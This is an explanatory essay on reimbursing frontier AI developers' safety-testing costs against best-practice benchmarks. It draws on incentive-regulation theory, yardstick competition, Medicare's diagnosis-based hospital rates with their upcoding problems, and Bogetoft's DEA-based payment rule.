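# Reimbursing frontier AI developers' safety costs against best-practice benchmarks

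## Why it is hard to pay for safety work at the right price

Under reimbursement against a benchmark, a payer who does not know what a firm's work ought to cost bases the payment on what comparable firms spend on similar work, rather than accepting the firm's bill. Governments have paid hospitals this way, and European regulators use a version of it to limit what electricity and gas networks may collect. The method could in principle be used to pay frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, for testing those models and keeping them under control.

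As of October 2026, no regulator appears to reimburse frontier AI developers' safety costs against best-practice benchmarks, and no published paper appears to apply the method to frontier AI. Any account of how it would work there has to draw on economic theory and precedents in other industries. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the heads of the leading AI companies signed a White House document in late September that signalled no regulation for now and listed voluntary steps, including working with an independent auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) leaves open who should fund these auditors and evaluators.

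### The parties and the work

A scheme would involve a regulator, which pays or sets the price, and a frontier developer, which does most of the safety work. It would often also involve a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests the developer's models or checks its safety practices. There are few frontier developers and few evaluators. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counts only a handful of private companies as frontier developers, and CNBC describes the evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

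Developers spend safety money on several kinds of work. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon. In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and try to get a model past its safeguards. Monitoring means watching what a model and its users do once the model is running. Security includes guarding the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run a copy. Outside audits check whether the developer does what it claims. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses most of these among nine safety practices that a regulator might require.

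Some of the work produces safety output, meaning results that a payer can count. Buhl and colleagues sketch the evidence a developer might give a regulator, including an evaluation report with the script that produced it and a report by external red-teamers. Judging the worth of these reports is harder than counting them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test.

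### Who pays, how much, and for what

Who bears the cost of AI safety work, how much the government pays and what the payment rewards are separate choices, though people debating public funding tend to conflate them. A government could reimburse developers from a levy on those same developers, so that the industry bears the cost even though the state makes the payments. If payment rises with spending, developers have a reason to spend more. If it rises with the number of completed evaluations, they have a reason to complete many, perhaps shallow ones. If it depended on clean results, nobody would have much reason to find a problem.

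Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, object that many assessors depend financially on the companies they assess, which puts their objectivity at risk. Paying assessors from a public fund might solve that problem, but the fund's managers might still not know how much a given evaluation should cost.

The economic case for public compensation starts with the benefits of safety work that the developer cannot charge for. A test that uncovers a route to a dangerous pathogen protects people who never buy the model, and once the developer publishes its method, rivals can use it for free. A company that counts only its own gains will do less of this work than the public would want. Competition also discourages it, since a developer that spends two months on testing may lose customers to a rival that releases its model in the meantime. Schuett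 and colleagues base their advice to policymakers partly on the assumption that developers' incentives and the public interest diverge. Reimbursement would only partly correct this, because it would cover salaries and computing time but would not make up for the delay.

One argument against compensation is that whoever creates a risk should pay to control it. The developer chooses to build the model and keeps the profit. If taxpayers pay for safety, a dangerous product becomes cheaper to make, and companies will make more of it. Financial need is a weak reason to reimburse developers when, as CNBC reported, capital is flowing into the industry at historic levels. Some of the money would also pay for work that happens anyway, because AI companies already run evaluations in-house. Reimbursement also costs the public more than the amount paid out. Joskow (2014), in *Incentive Regulation in Theory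 and Practice*, describes the usual assumption that to give a firm one dollar, the government must in effect raise 1 + λ dollars, where λ reflects the inefficiency of the tax system. If λ is 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, a reimbursement of $100 costs the public $130.

Much of the benefit to others used to justify compensation comes from preventing harm that the developer's own product would have done, and a legal duty to test could prevent that harm without a subsidy. Public payment is easiest to defend for knowledge that rivals can use, such as a test method or a warning. But rejecting subsidies entirely would still not settle the right price for safety work. If the law requires developers to buy an outside audit, someone still has to judge whether the fee is fair, and that person knows no more about the cost of an audit than a government paying for it would.

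### Hidden costs and hidden effort

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014), explaining its economics prize for the French economist Jean Tirole, described the regulator's task as paying enough to make production worthwhile without spending tax money on needless profit. Tirole (2014), in *Market Failures and Public Policy*, his prize lecture, writes the firm's cost as

C = f(β, e, q) + ε

Here β (beta) is how cheaply the firm can work, e is the effort its managers put into saving money, q is what it produces and ε (epsilon) is luck. The firm knows β and chooses e, but the regulator can at best audit C.

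The unknown β creates a problem of hidden costs, which economists call adverse selection. One developer may have good test software and experienced staff, while another starts from nothing, and both gain by claiming to start from nothing. Hidden effort, or moral hazard, concerns what managers do to keep costs down, such as reusing old test code or bargaining with suppliers. A high bill can result from high underlying costs or from low effort, and an audit of the bill will not show which.

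Even C is less certain than the formula implies. Joskow notes that when a firm makes several products, the division of shared costs among them is partly arbitrary. A red-team exercise that finds a security hole also improves the product, and the engineers who build the monitoring may also build the commercial service. A developer could therefore book a lot of commercial work as safety work without falsifying any invoices. American utility regulators responded to a similar problem with uniform accounts, audits and a right to inspect the books, and a payer for AI safety work would need similar measures.

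### What each way of paying does

Suppose a developer reports spending 100 on a set of evaluations that it could have done for 70. The extra 30 is slack, meaning spending above the minimum needed for the output delivered. The regulator sees only the 100, so it cannot tell from this report whether the developer's true minimum was 70 or 95.

Under cost-plus payment, the regulator pays whatever the firm reports having spent, often with a mark-up. A developer that spends 100 gets 100 back, even if it could have done the work for 70. Without a mark-up, it gains nothing by saving the 30, because its payment would fall by the same amount. With a mark-up of 10 per cent, saving the 30 would cut its profit from 10 to 7. Joskow remarks that managers in this position may choose leisure over cutting costs.

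A fixed price does not depend on the developer's own cost, so the developer keeps whatever it saves. At a price of 90, it cuts its cost to its minimum of 70 and earns 20. That 20 is an information rent, the profit a firm makes because it knows its costs better than the payer does. The regulator would rather offer 70, but it does not know that 70 is enough. If it offers 60, the developer loses 10 even at its minimum cost. The developer will then refuse the work if it can. If the law compels it to continue, it can still run fewer attempts per test or hire cheaper red-teamers. But if the regulator offers 95 to keep in a developer whose minimum cost is 95, a developer whose minimum is 70 earns a rent of 25.

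Experience with utilities fits this picture fairly well. *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' longer background paper on the prize, cites studies in which telephone companies under price caps, a form of fixed price, charged lower rates and reported higher profits than companies under cost-based regulation. It also notes that firms that are already efficient may be more likely to end up under price caps. Agrell and Bogetoft's *Regulatory Benchmarking* (2017) describes a Danish revenue cap for electricity networks, dating from 2000, that was much looser than it looked. On average the companies used only 80 to 85 per cent of what the cap allowed. They could draw on the unused allowance later, which weakened the effect of any tightening of the rules, and Denmark abandoned the scheme at the end of 2003.

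Tirole also warns that a firm paid a fixed price can save money by skimping on quality, so the payer has to watch quality more closely. According to work summarised by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, how hard the payer should press on cost depends on when buyers can see quality. If they see it before purchase, good work leads to more sales, and the regulator can press hard on cost. If they discover it only afterwards, weaker cost incentives are better. Safety evaluations look like a severe case of this second situation, since a regulator may learn that a test was too shallow only after the model has done harm, or never. That is a reason to keep a good part of the payment tied to actual cost until someone can check the work.

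The regulator must also let the firm keep the rent it has earned. If it pays 90 and the developer spends only 70, it will face pressure to take back the 20 or cut the next price to 70. A developer that expects this will not reveal how cheaply it can work. Joskow reports a mild form of this problem in Britain, where regulators reset price caps about every five years. Firms appeared to make their greatest savings early in each period and to ease off as the review approached. Large rents also give a firm more reason to win over its regulator. Tirole advises against strong incentives where the regulator lacks independence and competition is weak.

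### Sharing the cost, and offering a choice

Cost-plus and fixed-price payment are two ends of a scale. Joskow writes the payment R as

R = a + (1 − b)C

where a is a fixed sum, C is the firm's cost and b, between 0 and 1, is the part of each unit saved that the firm keeps. With a and b both at 0 the firm simply gets its cost back. With b at 1 it receives a, whatever it spends.

Suppose b = 0.5 and a = 45, half of the fixed price of 90. A developer whose costs stay at 100 receives 95 and loses 5. If it cuts costs to 70, it receives 80 and keeps 10, half the rent it would keep under the full fixed price. But it may not get down to 70. Suppose the first 20 units of saving are easy, but each of the last 10 causes the managers trouble equivalent to losing 0.6. Under a fixed price, the developer keeps 1 for each unit saved, so the managers cut costs to 70. Under the shared formula, it keeps only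 0.5, so they stop at 80. The regulator then pays 85, less than under either pure method, but the developer's costs are 10 higher than they could be.

If a benchmark sets the fixed part of the payment, the formula becomes R = bC* + (1 − b)C. The cost norm, C*, is the benchmark's estimate of what the firm's output should have cost. The benchmark share, b, is the weight the payment gives to that norm instead of the firm's own cost, C.

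A regulator that sets a single b for every firm still has to guess what kind of firm it faces. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) showed how to base prices and subsidies on a firm's own cost report so that the firm gains nothing by lying. *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) added managers' effort and a regulator who can observe the final cost. Its solution was to let the firm choose from a menu of contracts.

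The developer that reports a cost of 100 shows why this helps. Suppose the regulator thinks its minimum cost is equally likely to be 70 or 95. A single fixed price would have to be 95 to cover both cases. The regulator could instead offer a choice between a fixed price of 80 and plain reimbursement of cost. A developer that can do the work for 70 takes the fixed price, because the profit of 10 outweighs the trouble of cutting its costs. A developer that needs 95 would lose money at 80, so it takes reimbursement and bills 100. The regulator pays 90 on average instead of 95, and the developer's choice reveals which minimum it has. The full model has a range of contracts. The most efficient firm chooses a fixed price, less efficient firms choose a smaller b and earn less rent, and the least efficient earns none.

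Such a menu requires the regulator to know how likely each level of cost is, which is hard to know. A simpler menu may work nearly as well. The Academy's background paper cites a result by the economist William Rogerson that a menu of two contracts, one fixed-price and one cost-reimbursing, captures at least three quarters of the gain from the ideal menu if all cost levels in the range are equally likely and the burden of effort rises quadratically. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, applied a menu to electricity companies' capital spending, according to Oxera's *In praise of the economics of regulation* (2018), and some American regulators have let firms choose between a price cap and cost reimbursement.

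Better information can remove the rent that comes from the regulator's ignorance, which no menu can do. If the regulator learned from other developers' spending that the work costs between 70 and 75, it could safely offer a fixed price of 75, leaving a rent of at most 5. Yardstick regulation and data envelopment analysis (DEA) can narrow the range in this way. Yardstick regulation sets one firm's payment from the costs of comparable firms, and DEA uses linear programming to estimate the lowest achievable cost from observed firms. Both need firms to compare, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Agrell and Bogetoft warn that firms may collude when the comparison group is small and its members work under similar regulation.

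## Medicare's hospital rates and the average-cost yardstick

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, had thousands of hospitals to compare when the government changed how it paid them in 1983. Until then it had reimbursed hospitals for the cost of treatment, which gave them little reason to economise. Medicare's spending grew about six times as fast as consumer prices in the period up to 1984, according to a survey cited in Tangerås's *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition* (2002).

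### A fixed rate for each diagnosis

Under the new arrangement, the Prospective Payment System, Medicare pays a hospital a flat rate for each admission. The rate depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG), a class of patients whose treatment should take similar resources. Researchers at Yale University had developed the groups to help hospitals measure their output (Savva, Debo and Shumsky, 2023, *Hospital Reimbursement in the Presence of Cherry Picking and Upcoding*). In 1983 there were 467 groups. Two were for concussion, and the one for patients with complications paid 33 per cent more than the other.

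To set a rate, Medicare uses hospitals' accounts to work out the average cost of treating a patient in the group, then adjusts it for local conditions such as wages. If the adjusted average is $8,000, a hospital that treats the patient for $7,000 keeps $1,000, and a hospital that spends $9,000 loses $1,000. In the formula R = bC* + (1 − b)C, the cost norm C* is the average and the benchmark share b is 1. As hospitals find savings, the average falls, which lowers the rates and eventually benefits taxpayers.

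Medicare can do all this without knowing what treating a concussion ought to cost, which helps explain why other payers copied it. England adopted payment by diagnosis group in 2003–04 and France in 2004, according to Dormont and Milcent (2018) in *Competition Between Hospitals*. They also report that payers in all three countries make exceptions that bring back some cost reimbursement, adding money for exceptionally long stays and repaying the cost of some expensive drugs and devices.

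### Shleifer's model

Two years after the change, Shleifer (1985) explained in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* why payment by comparison could work, and described Medicare's scheme as very similar to his own. His model has identical firms, each a monopoly in its own market. Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard (2000), in *Yardstick competition*, describe each firm as competing with a shadow firm, an imaginary rival whose costs are the average of all the other firms' costs. Those other firms are each firm's comparators.

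A firm has a unit cost of c, which it can lower by spending R(c) on, say, better equipment. A lower c requires more spending, and each further dollar off the unit cost is harder to achieve than the last. At a price p, customers buy q(p) units. The regulator may also pay the firm a lump sum T, so its profit is

π = (p − c)q(p) + T − R(c)

Taking one more dollar off the unit cost saves one dollar on every unit sold, or q dollars in all. It is worth doing as long as it costs less than q dollars. The efficient unit cost is therefore the one at which

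−R′(c) = q

where −R′(c) is the extra spending needed to take off one more dollar. The price should equal c, so that customers buy the product whenever it is worth at least what it costs to make.

A regulator who knew R(c) could work out the efficient cost and demand it. Shleifer's regulator does not know R(c) and sees only each firm's unit cost and what the firm spent to reach it. It sets firm i's price and lump sum from the other firms' figures:

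pᵢ = the average of the other firms' c

Tᵢ = the average of the other firms' R(c)

Firm i cannot change either number, and since the price determines the quantity it sells, it cannot change that either. It can only control its own total cost, cq + R(c), which it minimizes by choosing the c at which q + R′(c) = 0. This is also the condition for efficiency. Because the firms are identical, they all choose the same c. The average of the others' costs then equals each firm's own cost, the lump sum covers exactly what the firm spent on cost reduction, and profit is zero. The regulator gets the efficient result without paying any information rent.

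Suppose each hospital treats 1,000 patients at a starting cost of $10,000 each. Taking $1,000 off the unit cost requires spending $0.25 million, taking off $2,000 requires $1 million, and taking off $3,000 requires $2.25 million. If all the other hospitals have got down to $8,000, the payment is $8 million for the patients plus a lump sum of $1 million. One hospital's choices then look like this:

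| Unit cost it chooses | Spending on cost reduction | Total cost | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0 | $10.00m | $9.00m | −$1.00m |
| $9,000 | $0.25m | $9.25m | $9.00m | −$0.25m |
| $8,000 | $1.00m | $9.00m | $9.00m | $0 |
| $7,000 | $2.25m | $9.25m | $9.00m | −$0.25m |

The hospital does best by cutting its cost to $8,000, where cutting another dollar would cost $1,000 and save $1,000. It would make the same choice if the other hospitals had not cut their costs. Its payment would then be $10 million, and it would make a profit of $1 million. Every hospital has the same incentive, so they all cut their costs and the profit disappears.

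Leaving the firm's own cost out of the average matters more when there are few firms. One hospital among thousands has almost no effect on a national average. But if a regulator averaged the costs of four AI developers and included the developer it was paying, each dollar that developer cut from its costs would lower its payment by 25 cents.

### When the firms are not identical

Shleifer extended the scheme to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. The regulator estimates how much each difference usually adds to cost, and pays each firm what it expects a firm in those circumstances to spend. If hospitals in expensive cities spend $1,000 more per patient on wages, a city hospital gets $9,000 and a rural one gets $8,000. Medicare's adjustments for wages and location follow this logic. The scheme works only if firms cannot alter the characteristics the regulator measures. A hospital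 cannot move to a more expensive city to get a better rate, but it can influence the diagnoses it records for its patients.

Differences that the regulator cannot observe cause more trouble. Suppose half the hospitals in the example receive sicker patients than their records show, so that the lowest sensible cost is $8,500 for them and $7,500 for the others. The average is about $8,000. Each hospital with sicker patients loses about $500 per patient, or $0.5 million a year, even if it is well run, while the others earn the same amount in rent. All of them still have a reason to save, because the price does not depend on their own costs. But the regulator cannot tell an efficient hospital's loss from one caused by bad management. The efficient hospital may close, stop admitting the patients it loses money on, or give them less care.

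Dormont and Milcent point out that the model treats any difference in cost within a diagnosis group as inefficiency, because it assumes that hospitals are alike, patients with the same condition are alike and quality is fixed. If good care costs more, a hospital that gives better care than average is penalised as if it were wasteful. One remedy is to lower the benchmark share, though theorists disagree about how low it should be.

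### Sobel's objection about investment

Sobel (1999), in *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition*, found that comparing firms helps a regulator only when raising a dollar in tax costs the public more than a dollar, or when the public objects to paying needless profit. Otherwise, the regulator could offer a fixed price high enough for every firm to accept, because the information rent would only move money from taxpayers to shareholders. Both conditions seem likely to hold if the money goes to some of the world's best-funded companies.

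Sobel also showed that yardstick competition can discourage investments that would make efficient operation possible. Suppose a developer could spend 15 on software that lowers the cost of a set of evaluations from 95 to 70, a net gain to society of 10. If the regulator waits until the software exists, works out from other developers' figures that the evaluations now cost 70, and pays 70, the developer never recovers its 15. A developer that expects this will not build the software, and the evaluations will go on costing 95. A less well-informed regulator might have kept paying 95, and the 25 saved would have more than covered the developer's investment. For this reason, Sobel concluded that it may be best to limit what the regulator knows.

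Shleifer's firms also spend money to lower their costs, but his regulator announces the payment rule beforehand and the lump sum covers the spending. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche (2003), in *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, identify this advance commitment as crucial. In the models of Sobel and others, the yardstick achieves the ideal result only if the regulator can commit to the payment rule before firms invest.

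Even with a firm promise, developers may invest too little in anything their rivals can use. Canoy and colleagues list this among the side effects of yardstick regulation. If one developer pays for a testing tool and publishes it, and the tool lowers every other developer's cost by 10, the others' average cost falls by 10, and so does the payment to the developer that shared it. A payer would probably have to fund shared test methods separately.

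Faure-Grimaud and Reiche are more hopeful about repeated regulation, where a firm may hide a low cost for fear of a lower price next time. In their model, two firms with related costs each report a cost to the regulator, which checks a high claim against the other firm's report. Suppose a developer's minimum cost is either 70 or 95, and the other developer has an 80 per cent chance of having the same minimum. A developer that claims 95 receives 95, plus a bonus of 10 if the other also claims 95, but pays a penalty of 40 if the other claims 70. If its cost really is 95, the bonus and penalty cancel out on average. If its cost is 70, claiming 95 brings in an extra 25 but loses an average of 30 on the bonus and penalty, so the developer does better to tell the truth.

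When regulation goes on for years, a firm gains more by lying, so the penalty has to be larger. The penalty must also grow as the firms' costs become less alike. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche show that a series of short contracts no longer gives the ideal result if the amount a firm can be made to pay is limited. They think large companies can bear the risk. The test also works only if the other firm reports honestly. If two firms agreed to claim 95, both would collect the bonus.

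### What happened to costs and care

Medicare patients' average hospital stay fell by a quarter between 1980 and 1985, according to the survey that Tangerås cites. The comparison has no control group and starts three years before the new rates took effect, so some of the fall may have had other causes. The theory does predict shorter stays, since a hospital on a flat rate pays for every extra day itself. Canoy and colleagues also concluded from the data they had that hospitals had become more efficient.

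The effect on total spending is harder to judge. Tangerås describes an apparent success in reducing Medicare's inpatient spending, but the figure he cites is the length of stay. Some of the care that hospitals stop providing moves to clinics, nursing homes and families, so a shorter stay may save the public less than it saves the hospital. In 2000 the government extended fixed rates to outpatients.

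A 1987 study by Carroll and Erwin, cited by Tangerås, found no sign that patients were leaving hospital sicker than before, though many people had expected hospitals to save money by sending them home too early. The 1991 survey found "little direct, generalizable evidence" of worse care. These findings don't show that care stayed as good, because quality is hard to measure. Hospitals did have reasons to keep standards up. A hospital paid per patient earns more if its reputation attracts patients, and Medicare had review organisations checking whether patients received proper care.

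Governments have since treated early discharge as a real risk. In 2012 Medicare began to penalise hospitals whose patients return more often than a national benchmark predicts, and Britain penalises emergency readmissions within 30 days of discharge after planned treatment. The record of bonuses for good care is mixed. Dormont and Milcent describe an American experiment in which hospitals with bonuses at first improved faster than a control group, but after five years the two groups scored the same and deaths within 30 days had not fallen. In one region of England, a scheme with larger bonuses was associated with lower mortality. Bonuses can also lead hospitals to put less effort into care that the payer does not measure.

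### Choosing patients and changing their codes

A hospital can also profit from a fixed rate by choosing patients who cost less to treat. Savva and colleagues cite Newhouse's finding that hospitals of last resort, which cannot turn people away, had a disproportionate number of expensive patients. KC and Terwiesch found that specialist heart hospitals selectively admitted patients who were easy to treat. Medicare responded by dividing patients into narrower groups. By 2020 it had 761 groups, including three for concussion, and it paid 64 per cent more for the most complicated concussions than for the simplest.

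In a model that Savva and colleagues built on Shleifer's, dividing patients into more groups does not stop hospitals from selecting patients. Even when every patient within a group costs the same to treat, two types of hospital emerge. Some treat everyone and invest heavily in cutting costs. Others turn complex patients away and invest less because they have fewer patients to spread the investment over. The second type loses money on treatment but saves more than that on investment, so both types make a profit.

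Finer groups also give hospitals more chances to move a patient into a better-paid group, which is known as upcoding. A hospital can do this by adding a complication to the record or giving unnecessary treatment. Studies cited by Savva and colleagues found that American hospitals shifted patients with respiratory conditions into the better-paid pneumonia group, and that for-profit hospitals did so more than others. Dafny found that when Medicare changed its prices, hospitals moved patients towards the groups whose rates had risen most. Psaty and colleagues estimated that upcoding in heart failure alone cost up to $993 million a year.

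Some of this could be better record-keeping, since hospitals have more reason to record complications once they affect income. That explanation is less likely for the results of a German study. German hospitals are paid more for very premature babies, and the payment depends on birth weight, with large jumps at thresholds such as 1,000 and 1,500 grams. Jürges and Köberlein found that after these rates were introduced, many more babies were recorded just below the thresholds and correspondingly fewer just above them. They estimated the extra payments at €100 million between 2003 and 2010.

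In the model of Savva and colleagues, upcoding puts cheap patients back among expensive ones, which makes the truly expensive patients unprofitable again. Adding groups can then leave society worse off. They propose a second yardstick, the number of patients treated in each group. A hospital receives a bonus if it treats more patients in a group than comparable hospitals do, and pays a penalty if it treats fewer. They show that the right penalties can eliminate upcoding, and that any penalty reduces the number of patients turned away, though hospitals may still turn some away.

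### A fixed rate for each AI evaluation

Nobody has tried Medicare's method on frontier AI, but its effects would be fairly easy to work out. Suppose four developers each have to test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. A careful test, in which specialists spend weeks trying to get dangerous help from the model, costs 90, while a set of written questions costs 40. The regulator counts either one as a completed evaluation and pays each developer the average of what the other three spent.

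If one developer switches to the written questions, it receives 90 and keeps 50. Each careful developer now has comparators that spent 90, 90 and 40, so it receives about 73 and loses about 17, which gives it a financial reason to switch too. Once all four have switched, the rate is 40, and the lower spending appears in the accounts as a large gain in efficiency.

Hospitals had some protection against this because patients and their doctors can choose where to go, and deaths and readmissions can be counted. A developer's customers choose a model for what it can do, and few of them will know how thoroughly anyone tested it.

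Developers could also copy the hospitals' other methods. If the rate were higher for a new model than for an update, they would have a reason to call updates new models. If they could choose which tests to run, they would favour the ones that cost less than the rate. A regulator could limit both by deciding which tests each model needs. Canoy and colleagues add that this kind of payment suits activities with a clear beginning and end, such as a hospital stay. An evaluation fits that description better than continuous monitoring, for which the regulator would have to choose a unit to pay for, such as an hour of watching an AI agent work.

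A regulator that paid a fixed rate would therefore need to check quality before it paid. It could have outsiders repeat a sample of the evaluations, or give a developer's testers a model with a known hidden flaw and see whether they find it. It would also have to exclude evaluations that fail the check when it calculates the average. In the example, rejecting the written questions would bring the careful developers' rate back to 90.

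## Bogetoft's rule for reimbursing costs against best practice

The average of other firms' costs includes any waste by those firms, so a regulator that pays the average pays for some of that waste. It could instead pay what the cheapest comparison firm spent. Agrell and Bogetoft give formulas for both payments but note that neither works unmodified when firms deliver different services. For example, the costs of a hospital that mostly does heart surgery are a poor guide to what one that mostly does knee surgery should spend.

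In 1997 the economist Peter Bogetoft worked out a payment rule for such cases. The regulator uses data envelopment analysis (DEA) to estimate the lowest cost at which each firm could provide its mix of services. It then pays the firm's actual cost plus a fraction of the gap between the estimate and that cost. Bogetoft showed that, under certain assumptions, the regulator can't pay less without risking that an efficient firm makes a loss or that managers let costs rise.

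### How DEA finds the lowest cost

Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes proposed DEA in 1978. *DEA-Based Incentive Regimes in Health-Care Provision* (Agrell and Bogetoft, 2001) cites a bibliography of more than 1,000 papers on the method. To use DEA for cost norms, a regulator needs to know what each firm spent and how much of each output it produced. The regulator then looks for the cheapest combination of other firms that would have produced at least as much of each output as the firm it is judging.

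Suppose North hospital spends 100 on 40 heart operations and 10 knee operations, and South spends 100 on 10 heart operations and 40 knee operations. East spends 120 on 25 of each. Combining half of North with half of South gives 25 of each operation at a cost of 100. East's cost norm is therefore 100, and its efficiency score is 100/120, or about 0.83.

With more firms and outputs, a computer finds the combination by solving a linear programme:

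minimise λ₁C₁ + λ₂C₂ + … + λₙCₙ

subject to λ₁y₁ + λ₂y₂ + … + λₙyₙ ≥ y for every output, with every λ ≥ 0

Here C₁ is what comparator 1 spent, y₁ is how much of an output it produced, and y is how much the firm under review produced. The weight λ₁ (lambda) is comparator 1's share of the combination. In East's case both weights are 0.5, and the minimum is the cost norm C*.

The regulator can reach the same number by choosing prices for the outputs that make East's work worth as much as possible, without making any comparator's work worth more than that comparator spent. The best prices for East are 2 for each kind of operation. North's and South's 50 operations are then worth exactly the 100 they spent, and East's 50 are also worth 100. The regulator values each firm's work at the prices most favorable to that firm, which is useful when nobody agrees on how many knee operations a heart operation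 is worth.

### What each assumption adds

A combination of half of North and half of South is hypothetical. To treat it as achievable, the regulator has to make assumptions about how costs behave, and the norm depends on those assumptions. For example, with a single output, suppose firm A makes 10 units at a cost of 10, B makes 12 at a cost of 18 and C makes 8 at a cost of 12, and the regulator wants a norm for a fourth firm, D.

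| What the regulator assumes | Norm if D makes 9 | Norm if D makes 11 | Norm if D makes 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free disposal | 10 | 18 | none |
| Free disposal and convexity | 10 | 14 | none |
| The same, and firms can scale down | 9 | 14 | none |
| The same, and firms can scale up or down | 9 | 11 | 15 |

Free disposal means that if one firm made 10 units at a cost of 10, another could make fewer units at that cost. D should therefore be able to make 9 units at a cost of 10. Only B has made 11 or more units, so D's norm for 11 units is B's whole cost of 18.

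Convexity means that a firm can operate partway between two others. A firm halfway between A and B, for example, would make 11 units at a cost of 14. This assumption is reasonable if the work divides easily, but not if it depends on something a firm must buy whole, such as a secure laboratory.

The remaining assumptions concern scale. If a firm can run a smaller copy of A at a proportionally smaller cost, 9 units should cost 9. If it can also run a larger copy on the same terms, 11 units should cost 11. Economists call this constant returns to scale. Under constant returns, the weights in the linear programme can add up to anything. If firms can only scale down, the weights may add up to at most 1, and if they can't scale at all, the weights must add up to exactly 1.

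For any of these sets of assumptions, DEA produces the highest norm that fits the data. The regulator counts as possible only what firms have done and what the assumptions imply they could do, a principle called minimal extrapolation. If the data and the assumptions are right, D can always meet its norm and may be able to do better. Agrell and Bogetoft give the example of a hospital that could double its output from the same resources. DEA estimates that it could produce only about 30 per cent more, because no other hospital in the data has come close to that doubled output.

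This caution has legal value. In a 2024 presentation to Germany's energy regulator, Agrell ranked the requirements for a cost norm by their importance in court. He put feasibility first, ahead of equal treatment of large and small firms, resistance to bad data, and reproducibility by another team of analysts. A norm that no real firm could meet may invalidate the whole method and every decision based on it. He regards minimal extrapolation as the main theoretical reason for regulators to use DEA, though users more often praise DEA for not requiring them to choose a cost formula in advance.

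However, the norm may be too strict if its assumptions are wrong. Assuming constant returns, D's norm for making 15 units is 15, although no firm has ever made more than 12. If a firm that size needs an extra layer of management, D may be unable to meet the norm.

### The payment rule

Bogetoft's rule comes in two versions, depending on whether the regulator can verify what the firm spent. Agrell and Bogetoft (2013), in *Benchmarking and regulation*, set out both. If it can verify costs, it pays

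R = k + C + b(C* − C)

This is the earlier formula with benchmark share b, R = bC* + (1 − b)C, plus a lump sum k. The lump sum depends on what the firm could earn by doing something else, and it is zero if the firm has no better alternative. If the regulator can't verify the firm's cost, it pays k + C*, so the firm's spending doesn't affect the payment.

In both versions, the regulator calculates C* from other firms' figures only. With constant returns and a benchmark share of 0.5, the three firms from the last example fare as follows:

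| Firm | Output | Actual cost | Cost norm | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 15 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 12 | 18 | 12 | 15 | −3 |
| C | 8 | 12 | 8 | 10 | −2 |

A's comparators both spend 1.5 per unit, so its norm is 10 × 1.5 = 15. A spent 5 less than its norm and keeps half of that saving. The cheapest comparator for B and C is A, which spends 1 per unit, so their norms are 12 and 8. An average-cost yardstick would have given B a norm of 15, because it would have averaged A's unit cost with C's, which is as high as B's.

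If B and C matched A by getting their costs down to 1 per unit, A's norm would fall to 10 and its profit would disappear. Every firm would then receive exactly what it spent, and the regulator's total bill would fall from 37.5 to 30.

For the cheapest firm, excluding its own costs from the norm matters even more under this rule than under an average. If the regulator included A's costs, A would be its own cheapest comparator and its norm would be 10. It would receive 10 and make no profit. If A then let its costs rise to 15, the norm would also rise to 15 and A would still break even, so it would have no financial reason to save.

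Agrell and Bogetoft describe how this could spread. An ordinary DEA score can't exceed 1, and every firm on the efficiency frontier gets a 1. Suppose two firms each specialise in something the other does little of. Either can reduce its effort slightly and stay on the frontier, because nobody else does quite what it does. The other can then do the same, and so on until both are making the least effort they can get away with. A score calculated without the firm's own data can exceed 1, which economists call super-efficiency. A's score is 15/10, or 1.5, which means that it could have spent 50 per cent more and still matched the best of the others.

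### Why no lower payment is safe

The argument depends on what managers want. In Bogetoft's model they care about profit, and they also enjoy slack, such as easier deadlines or a larger staff, though less than they enjoy profit. If M is the lowest cost at which the firm could produce its output, its slack is C − M. Managers try to maximise

U = (R − C) + ρ(C − M)

where ρ (rho), a number between 0 and 1, is what a dollar of slack is worth to them compared with a dollar of profit. The firm knows M. The regulator knows only what the other firms spent and which general assumptions about costs hold, such as constant returns.

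When managers waste another dollar, the firm's profit falls by b, because the payment covers only 1 − b of the extra cost. Wasting that dollar is worth ρ to the managers. If b is larger than ρ, they lose by wasting money and will cut the firm's cost to M. If b equals ρ, they are indifferent, and the theory assumes they choose the lower cost. A regulator that doesn't want to rely on that assumption can set b slightly above ρ.

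An efficient firm always at least breaks even. The norm combines what other firms have actually done, so a firm with the same technology could do it too, and its minimum cost M can't be higher than C*. A firm that spends M therefore receives M plus a share of the gap between C* and M, which is never negative. Afsharian, Ahn and Thanassoulis, in *Incentivizing Centrally Regulated Units to Improve Performance*, quote Bogetoft's requirement that every firm "must get a utility of at least 0", so that all firms accept the scheme whatever they privately know about their costs.

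The regulator can't safely pay less. If A spends 15, B's and C's figures don't rule out that 15 is the least it can spend, in which case A would make a loss on any lower payment and refuse the work. The regulator must therefore be willing to pay 15 to a firm that spends 15. But A's true minimum is 10, so it could spend 15 and have 5 of slack, which is worth 2.5 to its managers if ρ is 0.5. To persuade them to spend only 10, the regulator has to leave them a profit of at least 2.5, which means paying at least 12.5. This is the payment under the rule when b equals ρ.

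If the benchmark share were 0.4, A's managers would get a profit of only 2 from spending 10, so they would prefer the slack. If it were 0.8, they would cut costs just as they do at 0.5, but the regulator would pay 14, 1.5 more than necessary.

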